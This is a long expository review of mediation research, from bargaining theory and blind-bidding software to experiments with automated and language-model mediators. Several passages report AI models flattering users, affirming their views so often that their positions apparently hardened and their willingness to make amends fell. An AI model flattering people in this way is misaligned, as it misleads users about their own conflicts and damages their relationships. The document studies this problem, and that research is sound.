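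Studies of wars compare mediated disputes with unmediated ones, but governments choose which disputes to mediate. An analysis of 688 disputes between states found that mediation promoted peaceful settlement. Fey and Ramsay later looked separately at mediators who only carried information between the parties and had no independent source of it. These mediators had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, as the theorem predicts. But mediators may tend to get the hardest disputes, which would hide a real benefit.

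A laboratory experiment on conciliation avoids that problem, because the experimenters decided which pairs got help. Two "litigants" bargained over how to divide a loss, which was divided at random if they failed to agree. In some sessions a third participant, the conciliator, could suggest divisions. Everyone saw the suggestions and nobody had to accept them, so the conciliator could not act as a filter.

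Conciliators did not reduce the number of failed negotiations, but the experimenters had planned for only enough pairs to detect differences of around 15 percentage points or more. Conciliators also did not change the average settlement, except that pairs of selfish litigants agreed on more equal divisions. But pairs with a conciliator reached agreement significantly faster and with fewer offers. Even an untrained third party who is told nothing in confidence may therefore shorten a negotiation that would have ended in a deal anyway.

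## Computing a settlement from what each side reports

A conciliator who knows nothing about the parties' priorities can only guess at a good division. If both sides express their priorities as numbers, a program can score every possible package and discard any for which another package would be better for both.

### A worked example with 100 points

Suppose a union and a firm disagree about the wage, the firm's pension contributions and who controls the shift schedule. Each side privately divides 100 points among the three issues, giving the most points to what it cares about most.

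| Issue | Union's points | Firm's points |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 40 | 40 |
| Pension | 50 | 20 |
| Shifts | 10 | 40 |

On each issue, the union can get its way, the firm can get its way, or they can meet halfway and each get half their points. That makes 27 possible packages (3 × 3 × 3). The program discards a package if another one is better for one side and no worse for the other, which leaves seven. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the result if the two sides meet halfway on everything.

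| Wage | Pension | Shifts | Union's score | Firm's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Firm | Firm | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Firm | Halfway | Firm | 25 | 90 | 2,250 |
| Firm | Union | Firm | 50 | 80 | 4,000 |
| Halfway | Union | Firm | 70 | 60 | 4,200 |
| Union | Union | Firm | 90 | 40 | 3,600 |
| Union | Union | Halfway | 95 | 20 | 1,900 |
| Union | Union | Union | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | Halfway | Halfway | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

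The program still needs a rule for choosing among the seven. Nash's rule is to choose the package *a* with the largest value of

[*U*₁(*a*) − *U*₁(*SQ*)] × [*U*₂(*a*) − *U*₂(*SQ*)],

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the two sides' scores and *SQ* is the status quo, which they are left with if they don't agree. Suppose the status quo scores zero for both. The rule then selects the package in which they meet halfway on the wage, the union gets its way on the pension and the firm gets its way on shifts. The union scores 70 and the firm 60, so both do better than the 50 they would get by meeting halfway on everything.

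Three of the packages total 130, so adding the scores cannot choose between them. They differ only in the wage, which is worth 40 points to each side. Multiplying the scores favours a change when one side's score grows by a larger factor than the other's shrinks. Going from 50–80 to 70–60 multiplies the union's score by 1.4 and the firm's by 0.75, which raises the product. Going on to 90–40 multiplies them by 1.29 and 0.67, which lowers it. If the wage could be set anywhere between the two demands, this rule would give the union three-eighths of what it wanted on the wage, and each side would score 65.

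The rule also favors a party that can do well without a deal. If the status quo were worth 20 points to the firm, its gain would be 40 points from the 70–60 package and 60 from the 50–80 package. The products of the two sides' gains would be 2,800 and 3,000, so the rule would pick the second package and the firm would get its way entirely on wages.

### How a party gains by misreporting

The program has no source for these numbers except the parties. A firm that values the status quo at zero could claim to value it at 20 points, and would score 80 instead of 60. It could also misstate its priorities. The table shows what happens if the union is honest and the firm isn't.

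| Points the firm reports (wage, pension, shifts) | Package selected | Union's true score | Firm's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 20, 40 (honest) | Wage halfway, pension to union, shifts to firm | 70 | 60 |
| 50, 20, 30 | Wage and shifts to firm, pension to union | 50 | 80 |
| 70, 20, 10 | Wage to firm, pension and shifts to union | 60 | 40 |

If the firm moves 10 points from shifts to the wage in its report, it gains 20 points at the union's expense. If it moves 30 points, it loses control of the shifts, which it wanted as much as the wage, and both sides end up worse off than if it had been honest. In the bicycle sale, a buyer's lie about a single price changes how the surplus is shared, and may end the talks if the buyer names too low a price. With several issues, a lie can also lead to a signed deal that could have been better for both sides.

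The union can protect itself by lying too. If it reports 50 points for the wage, 40 for the pension and 10 for shifts, the program selects the 70–60 package whether the firm reports 50, 20 and 30 or is honest. The firm could then exaggerate further, with a growing risk of overdoing it.

### Blind bidding

The first settlement software that lawyers used in real cases dealt with a single number. In *Case Studies*, written for the Civil Justice Council in England, Ross and Silver found that the online services handling live disputes, apart from blind bidding, did little more than give people a place to talk.

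The best-known blind-bidding service was Cybersettle, which two former trial lawyers started, according to LawNext (2016). An insurer enters three offers and the claimant's lawyer enters three demands, and neither sees the other's figures. The program compares the first offer with the first demand, then the second pair, then the third. In an example from the patent, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, a case settles at the midpoint between the offer and the demand if the offer is at least 70% of the demand or no more than $5,000 below the demand. The parties agree on these margins in advance, and the program deletes any bids that fail to meet them.

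Suppose the insurer offers $40,000, $60,000 and then $80,000, while the claimant demands $120,000, $95,000 and then $90,000. The offers are 33%, 63% and 89% of the corresponding demands, and the third is high enough for them to settle at the midpoint, $85,000. The insurer pays $5,000 more than its highest offer, so the patent includes a calculator that shows insurers the most they could end up paying.

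Hidden bids, like Gertner and Miller's settlement escrow, let an insurer make a high offer early without weakening its later position, as infolaw's *Smart settlement* points out.

According to Government Technology, Cybersettle reported that by 2004 it had handled 83,000 transactions worth over half a billion dollars, or about $6,000 each. Pinsent Masons' *On-line mediator settles $12.5 million dispute* describes a much larger case, a product-liability claim that settled on the third attempt in under 24 hours. *Computers step in for lawyers at GE* (Sanchez, 2011) reports that GE's oil and gas division was trying a similar system in Italy for disputes under $65,000.

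These totals don't show how many of the cases would have stalled without the software. Indisputably's *Cybersettle and the Value of Online Dispute Resolution* includes an account from a lawyer who brought many claims against New York City, Cybersettle's main client. According to the lawyer, the two sides didn't use the program to reach a settlement. The lawyer and the city's claims adjuster first negotiated a figure and then typed it into the program, which returned the same figure. The adjuster could point to the program if anyone asked why the city had paid that much.

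This is one lawyer's account, but it fits what human mediators report. A mediator writing in Bloomberg Government's *A Mediator's Private Whisper Can Break a Million-Dollar Deadlock* says that clients who need a board's approval can defend a figure more easily if the mediator proposed it. So a figure from an outsider with authority can speed up a deal even if it contains no new information. The New York lawyer said that claims were settling faster, with less litigation, and that smaller claims had become worth taking on, so the city may also have received more claims.

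### Programs that propose whole packages

Blind bidding is of little use when a dispute involves more than money. Smartsettle, a commercial system, handles several issues and several parties and keeps each party's confidential information on a neutral website. Sarit Kraus and colleagues at Bar-Ilan University built on its procedure to write programs that mediate without a human mediator, and tested them on people. An earlier program for labour disputes, PERSUADER, relied on a database of past cases, and its developers never tested it with human negotiators.

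People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences. In *AutoMed*, Chalamish and Kraus (2010) had 24 pairs of students negotiate over a job contract. In each pair, one student divided points among the issues and scored the options, while the other only ranked them. Ranking took 3 minutes 32 seconds on average, and scoring took 5 minutes 6 seconds. The students who ranked also thought their answers were more accurate, although rankings contain less information.

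AutoMed, the mediator that Chalamish and Kraus built, therefore asks for rankings and estimates the value of each option by assuming that the options on an issue are evenly spaced. In one of their examples, a job applicant gives salary an importance of 5 and ranks the possible salaries as 7K, 12K and 20K, so 12K scores 2.5. AutoMed then gives 9.2 points to a package with 12K and the best pension and 8 to one with 20K and an ordinary pension, though an applicant with large debts might well prefer the second.

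The program ranks all the packages by score for each side and adds each package's two ranks, as a substitute for Nash's product. During the talks it considers only packages that each side would prefer to the other's latest offer. It proposes the one with the best combined rank, unless it proposed the same one in the last round or the package would help neither side enough. If the two sides agree on a package and the program calculates that another would be better for both, it suggests that one, much as the web-based system Inspire does with deals already made.

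Chalamish and Kraus tested AutoMed on 41 pairs of students who played Britain and Zimbabwe negotiating a tobacco treaty, with five issues and 432 possible agreements. All 21 pairs with the mediator reached a full agreement, compared with 15 of the 20 without it. Both countries preferred an agreement to the status quo, so the five failures were deadlocks. Mediated talks also ended sooner, after about 12 minutes instead of 17. But only 7 of the 21 pairs accepted a package AutoMed had proposed. The others reached their own agreements, and some of those negotiators said AutoMed had helped.

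This is good evidence that a program can prevent deadlocks when it knows what each side wants. The experimenters had assigned the preferences and given them to AutoMed directly, so participants could not misreport them. Chalamish and Kraus also admit that a program seeking the middle ground between the latest offers favours a party that refuses to concede. A real negotiator who understood this would make fewer concessions.

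A second trial was less encouraging about AutoMed. In *Bridging the Gap*, by Lin, Gev and Kraus, 65 pairs of computer science students argued by video as neighbours in a dispute over rubbish, noise and parking. The best balanced deal was worth 1,440 points to a pair, or 720 each. Pairs averaged 1,240 points together with no mediator, 1,241 with AutoMed and 1,404 with a newer program, AniMed*. AniMed* could propose terms on one or two issues at a time and stayed close to what the pair had already discussed. It also had a talking avatar that filled the screen and a calculator that showed each side the value of any package.

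How the mediator presented its proposals seems to have mattered at least as much as how it calculated them. When it showed them as plain text, without the avatar, the average was only 1,283. Participants with no mediator were about as satisfied as those with AniMed* (3.19 against 3.31 out of 4), although they had given up more than a tenth of the available points. People who have missed a better deal often don't know it, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to detect the loss.

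Trust may also be a problem. In *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019), people from two sides of a political conflict rated an automated mediator just as effective and fair as a human one, but slightly less trustworthy.

Language models may make it easier to collect preferences. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, had 38 students prepare for a dispute between roommates by talking for 8 to 10 minutes with either a language model or a professional mediator. The model estimated the students' priorities and attitudes with an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the professionals, but it did not compute a settlement. The conversation may also have changed the preferences it was meant to measure. On average, students who talked to the model rated the issues as more important afterwards, while students who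 talked to a human rated them as less important. Bergen and Kraus link this to the model's tendency to agree with people, which a revised prompt cut by about half.

### Settlement figures from a language model

A language model can also read the documents in a dispute and suggest a figure without asking anyone for points. In the Kluwer Mediation Blog post *What happened when I asked a robot to provide some mediation advice* (2022), the mediator Bruce Greig gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a made-up case in which Alice has a 65% chance of winning £500,000 at trial and will otherwise pay £100,000 in legal fees. A trial is worth 0.65 × 500,000 − 0.35 × 100,000 = £290,000 to her on average, so a higher offer is worth taking. GPT-3 at first replied only that Alice should continue to trial.

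Three years later the results were much better. Greig (2025), in *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, describes a series of prompts that lead a model to summarise a dispute, list the possible results of a trial, estimate their probabilities, calculate the expected value and suggest a settlement. Once he had refined the prompts, the model's figure was within 10% of the actual settlement in each of twelve anonymised disputes.

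This is a striking result, but the test was small and had no safeguards against wishful thinking, and Greig is building a settlement service based on the method. He doesn't say whether he refined the prompts on the same twelve disputes. If he did, part of the accuracy comes from fitting the prompts to the known answers. Even if the cases were new to the model, a method that is wrong a fifth of the time would get all twelve right about 7% of the time. He also doesn't compare the method with a simple guess, such as the midpoint between the last two offers.

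All twelve disputes had settled, so the test can't show that a model's figure would resolve one that hadn't. A model that predicts settlements accurately will also reproduce whatever advantage the richer or more patient party had, so its figure may not be fair. An accurate forecast could still help two parties who each expect to win in court, but only if both believed it. Greig doubts that most people would trust a number from an AI yet, so he plans to show them shorter analyses first to build confidence.

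Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a case in which a mediator used such a number only as a fallback. A landlord wanted $550,000 from the guarantor of a lease, who refused to pay more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure, and it suggested $275,000. Without revealing it, Sankary asked both sides whether they would accept ChatGPT's number if they failed to agree, and they said yes. They went back to bargaining and settled at $270,000.

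By agreeing to be bound, the parties had made ChatGPT a fallback arbitrator. If they failed to settle, they now faced an unknown sum somewhere between their positions rather than a lawsuit, and people who dislike risk will usually accept a guaranteed sum close to what they expect instead. A sealed figure from a retired judge might have worked just as well. It might also have failed if each party had expected the number to favour them, since neither would then have had a reason to settle first. Sankary went further than the Singapore Mediation Centre's guide for mediators, SMC (2026), which lets AI suggest proposals but leaves managing an impasse to the human mediator.

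ChatGPT's figure was within 2% of the settlement, while the midpoint of the two opening positions, $335,000, was 24% above it. The match is less impressive because Sankary knew the figure while the talks continued and could have unintentionally steered the parties towards it, even though they hadn't seen it. This is also a single case, and mediators are more likely to write about a method that worked than one that didn't. The result still makes the idea worth testing. To find out how often the method helps, mediators would have to offer it in a randomly chosen half of their stalled cases and report every result.

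## Language models as mediators in live disputes

Sankary's landlord and guarantor settled at $270,000, but nobody knows what they would have done without ChatGPT's hidden figure. To find out whether a mediator changes anything, researchers have to choose at random which disputes get one. Hale and Gratch did this with their role-play about a basketball jersey, giving 55 disputes an AI mediator, 50 a human one and 59 none.

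### An experiment with an artificial buyer

In all 164 disputes, a person played the seller and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o played the buyer. In earlier role-plays of the same dispute, talks had usually broken down when a seller answered an angry buyer with more anger, but many human buyers never got angry. Hale and Gratch used a model as the buyer so that the mediators would have conflict to work on. They told the sellers only afterwards that the buyer was a model.

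The seller and buyer took turns typing messages. After eight messages, either could propose a final deal or walk away. Sellers received $3.50 for taking part and could earn up to $3 more, depending on how well the deal met the priorities they had stated beforehand. The novices who acted as human mediators earned a bonus only if the two sides agreed.

The AI mediator consisted of two OpenAI models. After every message, GPT-5 mini rated the need to step in from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. The human mediators worked from nearly the same instructions, which listed reasons to step in, such as personal attacks, deadlock and misunderstandings. Both the AI and human mediators could see how each side had divided its 100 points among the issues.

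| Mediator | Disputes | Deals | Walkouts | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 29 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 27 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Novice human | 50 | 21 | 29 | 58.0% |

The AI mediator had the lowest impasse rate, but chance could easily have produced this ranking. If mediators made no difference, gaps at least this large would appear in about 53% of such experiments (p = .53). The data are consistent with the AI mediator cutting the impasse rate by 25 percentage points compared with no mediator, or raising it by 11.

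### How many disputes a proper test would need

Suppose the true impasse rates were exactly those in the table. The number of disputes needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. For the AI against the human mediators, this is 7.85 × 0.493/0.0115, or about 340 disputes per group. For the AI against no mediator, it is 7.85 × 0.4975/0.00485, or about 805, because the gap is smaller. With the groups they had, Hale and Gratch stood about a 20% chance of detecting the first difference and a 12% chance of detecting the second. They could have reliably detected only a very large effect, a fall of about 25 points from the unmediated rate.

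The artificial buyer made the test easier. When people play both sides of this dispute, only about one pair in five fails to agree. If an AI mediator prevented the same share of those failures, about one in eight, the rate would fall from 20% to 17.4%, and a trial would need about 3,600 disputes per group to detect the drop. That is too many for most university laboratories, but a large online marketplace could run such a trial.

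Beating the human mediators would also prove little, because those mediators may not have helped. Their disputes failed slightly more often than unmediated ones, as happened with the untrained mediators in Casella and colleagues' experiment. For disputes that would otherwise have no mediator, the relevant comparison is with no mediation, which needs 805 per group.

### Calmer sellers and more proposals

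The AI mediator did have a measurable effect on tempers. Hale and Gratch had another model, GPT-4.1, estimate how much anger, fear, sadness, joy and compassion each of the seller's messages expressed, then compared the messages just before and just after each intervention. Mediators tend to step in when tempers are high, and tempers may then cool without help. To account for this, Hale and Gratch also had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in, and measured the change there.

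The negative-emotion score fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, around the AI mediator's messages. It did not fall significantly around the human mediators' messages or at the marked points. Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with the AI, but the difference between the three groups was not significant (p = .11).

The negative score adds together the model's scores for anger, sadness and fear. The anger scores correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.58), but the sadness (0.10) and fear (0.03) scores hardly did. A drop in the negative score from one message to the next may also not last. In one dispute with a human mediator, the seller offered a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and asked the buyer to apologise and remove their review. The buyer agreed to return the jersey but would not apologise. The seller then said they did not negotiate with customers like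 this, and the talks ended. The average seller had given an apology only 15 points out of 100.

The AI mediator also suggested trade-offs across issues more often. Mediators could speak after each message from a disputant, and the AI used 38% of these openings to suggest a trade-off, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message, it offered two packages. In the first, the buyer would post a short apology, and the seller would take down the review and give a 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would pay to return the jersey for a full refund, and both would post neutral updates. A typical human mediator wrote that both sides would have to make some compromises.

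It is less clear whether these proposals led to better deals. Hale and Gratch scored each dispute for how much room it left for trade-offs, using one minus the cosine similarity of the points the two sides assigned to the issues. The score is 0 when both sides care about the issues in the same proportions, and it rises as their priorities diverge. A dispute between this buyer and a seller with average priorities scores about 0.08, since both care most about the refund. If the seller instead put 60 points on removing the buyer's review, 10 on the refund and 15 on each of the other two issues, the score would be about 0.54.

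Buyers and sellers together earned more points with the AI mediator than with a human one when there was more room for trade-offs, but the evidence was marginal (p = .056). It was a little stronger for the sellers' points alone (p = .04) and weaker for the buyers' (p = .16). The analysis compares the AI only with human mediators, so it doesn't show that the AI produced better deals than no mediator would have. Walkouts count as zero points, so the result doesn't separate failures to reach a deal from deals that left points unclaimed. Hale and Gratch did not measure how long the disputes took, so their study provides no evidence about late deals.

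The AI also knew each side's priorities exactly from the start, an advantage few mediators have. In a real dispute, a mediator would have to learn those priorities from the parties, who have reasons to distort them.

### Judging messages by how they read

Earlier studies tested language models without letting them speak to the disputants. For *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) wrote 50 short disputes of four messages each, about matters such as barking dogs and undelivered parcels. Some of the co-authors and GPT-4o then acted as mediators. Each picked up to three tactics, such as suggesting a break or holding private meetings, from a Canadian government list of 13. Each also wrote a message to the disputants, and GPT-4o based its messages on the tactics the humans had picked. Evaluators then compared the results without knowing which were the model's.

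The evaluators preferred the model's choice of tactics in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, with 9 ties. They rated the model's writing better in 60% of disputes and at least as good in 84%. They marked the humans down for misunderstanding the dispute, assigning blame and proposing very specific solutions. None of the people involved had mediation training or spoke English as a first language, so fluent writing alone may have given the model an advantage. Nobody replied to any of the messages, so the study could not show whether they would have helped.

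Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, got a similar result with the jersey dispute. They had GPT-4 read 1,782 finished role-plays, one exchange at a time, and rate the need to intervene on a scale of one to ten. The ratings averaged 5.5 for disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 for those that ended in a deal. Of 106 people who compared the model's interventions with those of novice humans, 71 preferred the model's.

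In Hale and colleagues' second study, people played the buyer, the seller and the mediator in 98 live disputes. When the human mediator stepped in, 81% of disputes ended in a deal, compared with 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then asked GPT-4o when it would have stepped in. Of the disputes whose mediators had timed their messages most like the model, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% of the others. Hale and colleagues suggest that mediating like a language model leads to better outcomes.

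That may be true, but easy disputes may simply produce both similarity to the model and good outcomes. In a friendly dispute, the human mediator and the model both have little reason to speak, so their timing matches, and the parties settle anyway. In a long and bitter one, they have many more chances to differ, and the talks are more likely to fail. The link between similar timing and good outcomes was also not quite significant (p = .08), though the link was significant for a second measure, which compared the mediators' reasons for stepping in (p = .013).

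### How a pleasant mediator can harden positions

If evaluators like a message because it is agreeable, it may be the wrong one to send. This matters most when a mediator meets one side alone, because nobody from the other side is there to object. An AI also has the most room to help in private preparation. In Wissler and Hinshaw's survey of over 1,000 mediators, cited by Bergen and Kraus, 34% skipped substantive talks before the first session in civil cases, and 61% did so in family cases.

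When students in Bergen and Kraus's study prepared for a dispute with roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests, the language model estimated the students' priorities more accurately than the professional mediators did. But it was also much more flattering, affirming what the student had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the professionals.

On a five-point scale, the students' ratings of how important the issues were rose by an average of 0.20 after a conversation with the model and fell by 0.36 after one with a professional. Bergen and Kraus interpret the rise as a hardening of positions. If they are right, a deal would be harder to find, because trading across issues requires each side to give something up, and a student who now cares more about chores, quiet hours and guests would be less willing to do so. But there were only 38 students, and Bergen and Kraus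 report no significance test for this difference.

In Bergen and Kraus's system, a module already checked every message before the student saw it, but it rejected only 2.6% of them. One friendly remark does no harm, and the problem appeared only when the remarks accumulated over a conversation. So Bergen and Kraus rewrote the prompts, telling the model to affirm less, question vague answers, and ask how the roommates might see things and how likely the student's plan was to work. They also made the checking module stricter, and it then stepped in on 22.2% of messages.

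With the new prompts and 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the professionals' rate. Bergen and Kraus don't report whether these students' positions hardened, so it is unclear whether reducing the flattery solved the problem it was thought to cause. The students became significantly more confident about negotiating. Their trust in the mediator rose from 3.00 to 3.41 out of 5, but the increase was not significant. With the original prompts, trust had risen significantly, from 2.80 to 3.47. People may trust a mediator slightly less if it pushes back. None of the students went on to negotiate, so the effect of either version on a deal is unknown.

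There is stronger evidence that flattery itself changes how people see a conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. They randomly assigned each person to a model that tended to endorse their behaviour, about as often as commercial chatbots do, or to one that didn't. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

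In another experiment, 804 people read invented conflicts in which most outsiders thought the main character was in the wrong. A flattering reply raised participants' sense of being right by about two points and cut their willingness to make amends by 28%. This may be partly because the flattering models mentioned the other person less often. Cheng and colleagues' 2026 version in *Science* covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and reaches the same conclusion.

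These findings lend some support to the lawyers who told Law360 that AI makes clients harder to settle with. They aren't conclusive, because feeling in the right is different from expecting to win in court, the participants reported only their intentions, and the conflicts were fairly minor. But the experiments do show that an AI adviser's tone can make people less willing to compromise, which Bergen and Kraus's small study could only suggest.

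An AI that prepares the two sides separately could do harm by telling each that it is right. Flattery should be less of a danger in a joint chat like Hale and Gratch's, because praise for one side's position would annoy the other. Satisfaction ratings would not reveal the problem, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering model's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

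### When language models play the disputants

Because real mediations are confidential and role-plays with people are expensive, some researchers use language models as the disputants as well as the mediator. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran over 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 civil disputes from a database kept by China's Supreme People's Court. The main model was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model.

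When Chen and colleagues gave the parties no particular instructions, all of them accepted the mediator's final proposal in 82% of the simulations. This fell to 29% when the researchers told one randomly chosen party to put its own interests first, and to 11% when they told every party to do so. It rose to 99% when they told every party to compromise. The success rate therefore depended heavily on a line or two about the parties' character. Every simulation had a mediator, so the figures don't show how the parties would have done without one.

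To check whether the simulations were realistic, Chen and colleagues had legal experts compare 20 of them with versions of the same mediations written by other legal experts. On most points, the first group could not choose between them. The second group had to imagine what was said, because the court's records leave out the mediation itself. The check therefore shows that the models argue the way lawyers expect, but angry people may argue differently.

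*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) included simulations with no mediator. It used six training exercises from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, each with several parties and issues. Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic, played the parties. GPT-4.1 acted as mediator, with either simple prompts or prompts based on theories of mediation. GPT-4.1 also scored how far the parties agreed at each point in the conversation. The table shows how many percentage points the agreement score rose from the first ten turns to the last ten.

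| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Mediator with simple prompts | Mediator with theory-based prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |

The mediator with theory-based prompts added about 3.9 points to the agreement score both when the parties were competing and when they were accommodating. This raised the score by more than half for competing parties and by about a fifth for accommodating ones. When the parties were avoiding difficult topics, both mediators did worse than no mediator, perhaps because they interrupted parties who were already making progress on the easier issues. Each figure is an average over only 30 conversations, so the small differences mean little. A higher agreement score also doesn't mean the parties signed a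 deal.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well each of the mediator's messages dealt with the problems in the conversation. The ratings were almost unrelated to whether agreement then improved (a correlation of 0.01). If the same is true of human ratings, the evaluators who preferred the language models' messages in the earlier studies were judging something that has little to do with breaking a deadlock. Liu and colleagues offer an explanation more favorable to the ratings, that a good mediator sometimes has to bring a hidden disagreement into the open, which lowers agreement at first.

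Simulated disputants are weak evidence about human ones. They have nothing to lose, and they hold no grudge unless a prompt describes one. Models that readily affirm what users tell them may also give way too easily when they play a party, which could explain the 82% success rate in Chen and colleagues' default simulations. But when a model played Hale and Gratch's buyer, more than half of the unmediated disputes failed, compared with about a fifth when people play both sides. Researchers can use simulations to find out cheaply which prompts fail badly, as Liu and colleagues did with avoiding parties. Simulations would be direct evidence about outcomes only where AI agents bargain for both sides.

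### Trained mediators and real stakes

Apart from Bergen and Kraus, nobody seems to have compared a language-model mediator with professionals, and their professionals only prepared students for a negotiation that never took place. Hale and Gratch say that anyone planning to use AI in high-stakes disputes should first test it against trained mediators. Such a test would have to include many mediators because they differ a good deal in skill, as Larsen and colleagues found among used-car mediators. If an AI outperformed just three professionals, the reason might be that those three were weak.

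The best-known success for AI mediation, the Habermas Machine of 2024, drafts statements for groups discussing political questions. Hale and colleagues note that groups using it found common ground more often than groups with human mediators. Nobody gives up money or a legal claim by endorsing a group statement, so this result doesn't show whether an AI can get a buyer to pay more or a union to accept less.

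The largest stake for anyone in Hale and Gratch's experiment was a $3 bonus. Yang and Nyarko tested their mediator on more people, 344 in all, but it stepped in only after the negotiation had ended. Sukran Dinc, Onur Kesten and Selcuk Ozyurt plan to test mediation during the bargaining, with paid stakes, although their mediator is a program with fixed rules rather than a language model. They plan to have 240 people bargain through the program and another 240 exchange offers freely, according to *An experiment on algorithmic mediation* (2026), their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments.

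Each participant plays ten short rounds for points that affect their pay. The researchers will compare how often people reach a deal, how much they earn in total and how far their demands exceed what they could get without a deal. They will also test whether women and men fare differently when they can see each other's gender. The trial is due to run until March 2027. The researchers calculate that it is large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so it could miss an effect as small as the gap between the AI mediator and no mediator in Hale and Gratch's experiment.

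Companies are already selling AI mediators, although the Program on Negotiation says that AI-driven mediation isn't yet the norm. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* describes Adri, a mediator that Dyspute.ai runs on two language models. The company instructs Adri to work only from the case file, stay off the internet and ignore any demographic information about the parties. It also scores every message and proposal for abusive language or poor quality. These precautions should reduce invented facts and some kinds of bias, but they don't show how many more cases would settle with Adri than without it. Dyspute.ai could find out by offering Adri to a random half of the parties who ask for it and comparing the number of deals in each half.

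## Telling the mediator the truth, before and after a deal

Unlike Hale and Gratch's AI mediator, most mediators have to ask each side for its priorities. As Yang and Nyarko describe the problem, a side that answers openly takes all the risk of doing so but shares the gains with the other side.

In the bicycle sale, delivery would cost the seller $5 and be worth $20 to the buyer, who has no car. If the buyer mentions having no car, the seller can offer delivery, which gives them another $15 to share. But the seller also learns that the buyer would struggle to collect the other bicycle across town, and may hold out for $20 more. If the seller gets that $20 and they split the $15 equally, speaking up leaves the buyer $12.50 worse off and the seller $27.50 better off. So the buyer keeps quiet, and they settle on $70 without delivery.

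The buyer might tell a mediator who promised to keep the secret. Let *g* be the buyer's share of the extra gain, *L* what the buyer would lose if the seller found out, and *q* the probability of that happening. Telling the mediator pays if

*g* > *q* × *L*.

Here *g* is $7.50 and *L* is $20, so the buyer should speak if the chance of a leak is below 37.5%. A designer can make honesty worthwhile by building a mediator that leaks less often, which lowers *q*, or by waiting until a leak would do less harm, which lowers *L*.

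### Improving a deal after signing

In 1985, Howard Raiffa of Harvard Business School proposed the post-settlement settlement, in which the parties first reach a deal and then look for a better one. Weiss's *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* describes a simple version, in which the parties pause before carrying out their agreement and ask each other whether they can improve it. In the version that Yang and Nyarko tested, a neutral third party talks to each side privately and then proposes a new agreement, which takes effect only if both accept.

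Once the buyer and seller have signed for $70, the buyer can refuse any change, so the seller can't use the news about the car to charge more for the bicycle, and *L* falls almost to zero. Yang and Nyarko describe a buyer who needs a web domain soon for a product launch. The seller could exploit that deadline before the two agree on a price, but afterwards the buyer can mention it safely. A seller who had been trying not to look eager can then also admit to wanting a quick sale.

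An auction experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang (2020) suggests that people share information more readily after a deal than before one. Suppliers competed for a project and knew which location the buyer valued most. When that location was also the cheapest for them, revealing it before the auction could let competition push the price down, but the winner could reveal it afterwards and keep the savings. In the experiment, 42% of bidders recommended the buyer's preferred location before the auction, compared with 94% of winners after it.

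Signing doesn't remove every reason to lie, since the two sides still have to divide the $15 from delivery. Suppose the mediator raises the price by the midpoint between the seller's stated cost and the buyer's stated value. Honest answers of $5 and $20 add $12.50 to the price, and each side gains $7.50. If the buyer claims that delivery is worth only $10, the price rises by only $7.50 and the buyer gains $12.50. But if the buyer names less than $5, there is no delivery. The Myerson–Satterthwaite problem therefore remains on a smaller scale, but it can cost the parties only the extra $15, not the original $60.

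Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that a sceptic could call the procedure just another negotiation with better fallbacks, and they cite evidence that better fallbacks may even make people less open. Signing also protects parties less if they will bargain again. If a firm tells a mediator after signing how much it would pay for flexible shifts, it loses leverage in the next contract if that information gets out. Parties who expect a second stage may also hold back concessions for it. A seller who would have included delivery to close the sale might hold it back and ask for money for it in the second stage.

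### Why early software rarely improved signed deals

In *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations* (1997), Arvind Rangaswamy and Richard Shell tested a program called Negotiation Assistant on a simulated sale. Each side put numbers on its preferences, and the program scored tentative deals. Of the 68 pairs that used it, 29 reached an "integrative" deal, one that creates extra value for the two sides to share, compared with only 4 of the 34 pairs that bargained face to face or by email.

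The program helped pairs much less if they had already settled. In 2016, Johannes Gettinger and colleagues found a similar pattern with Inspire, a web-based system, in a negotiation over bicycle parts.

| | Negotiation Assistant | Inspire |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose first deal both could improve | 14 | 163 |
| Pairs that entered a second stage | 6 | 52 |
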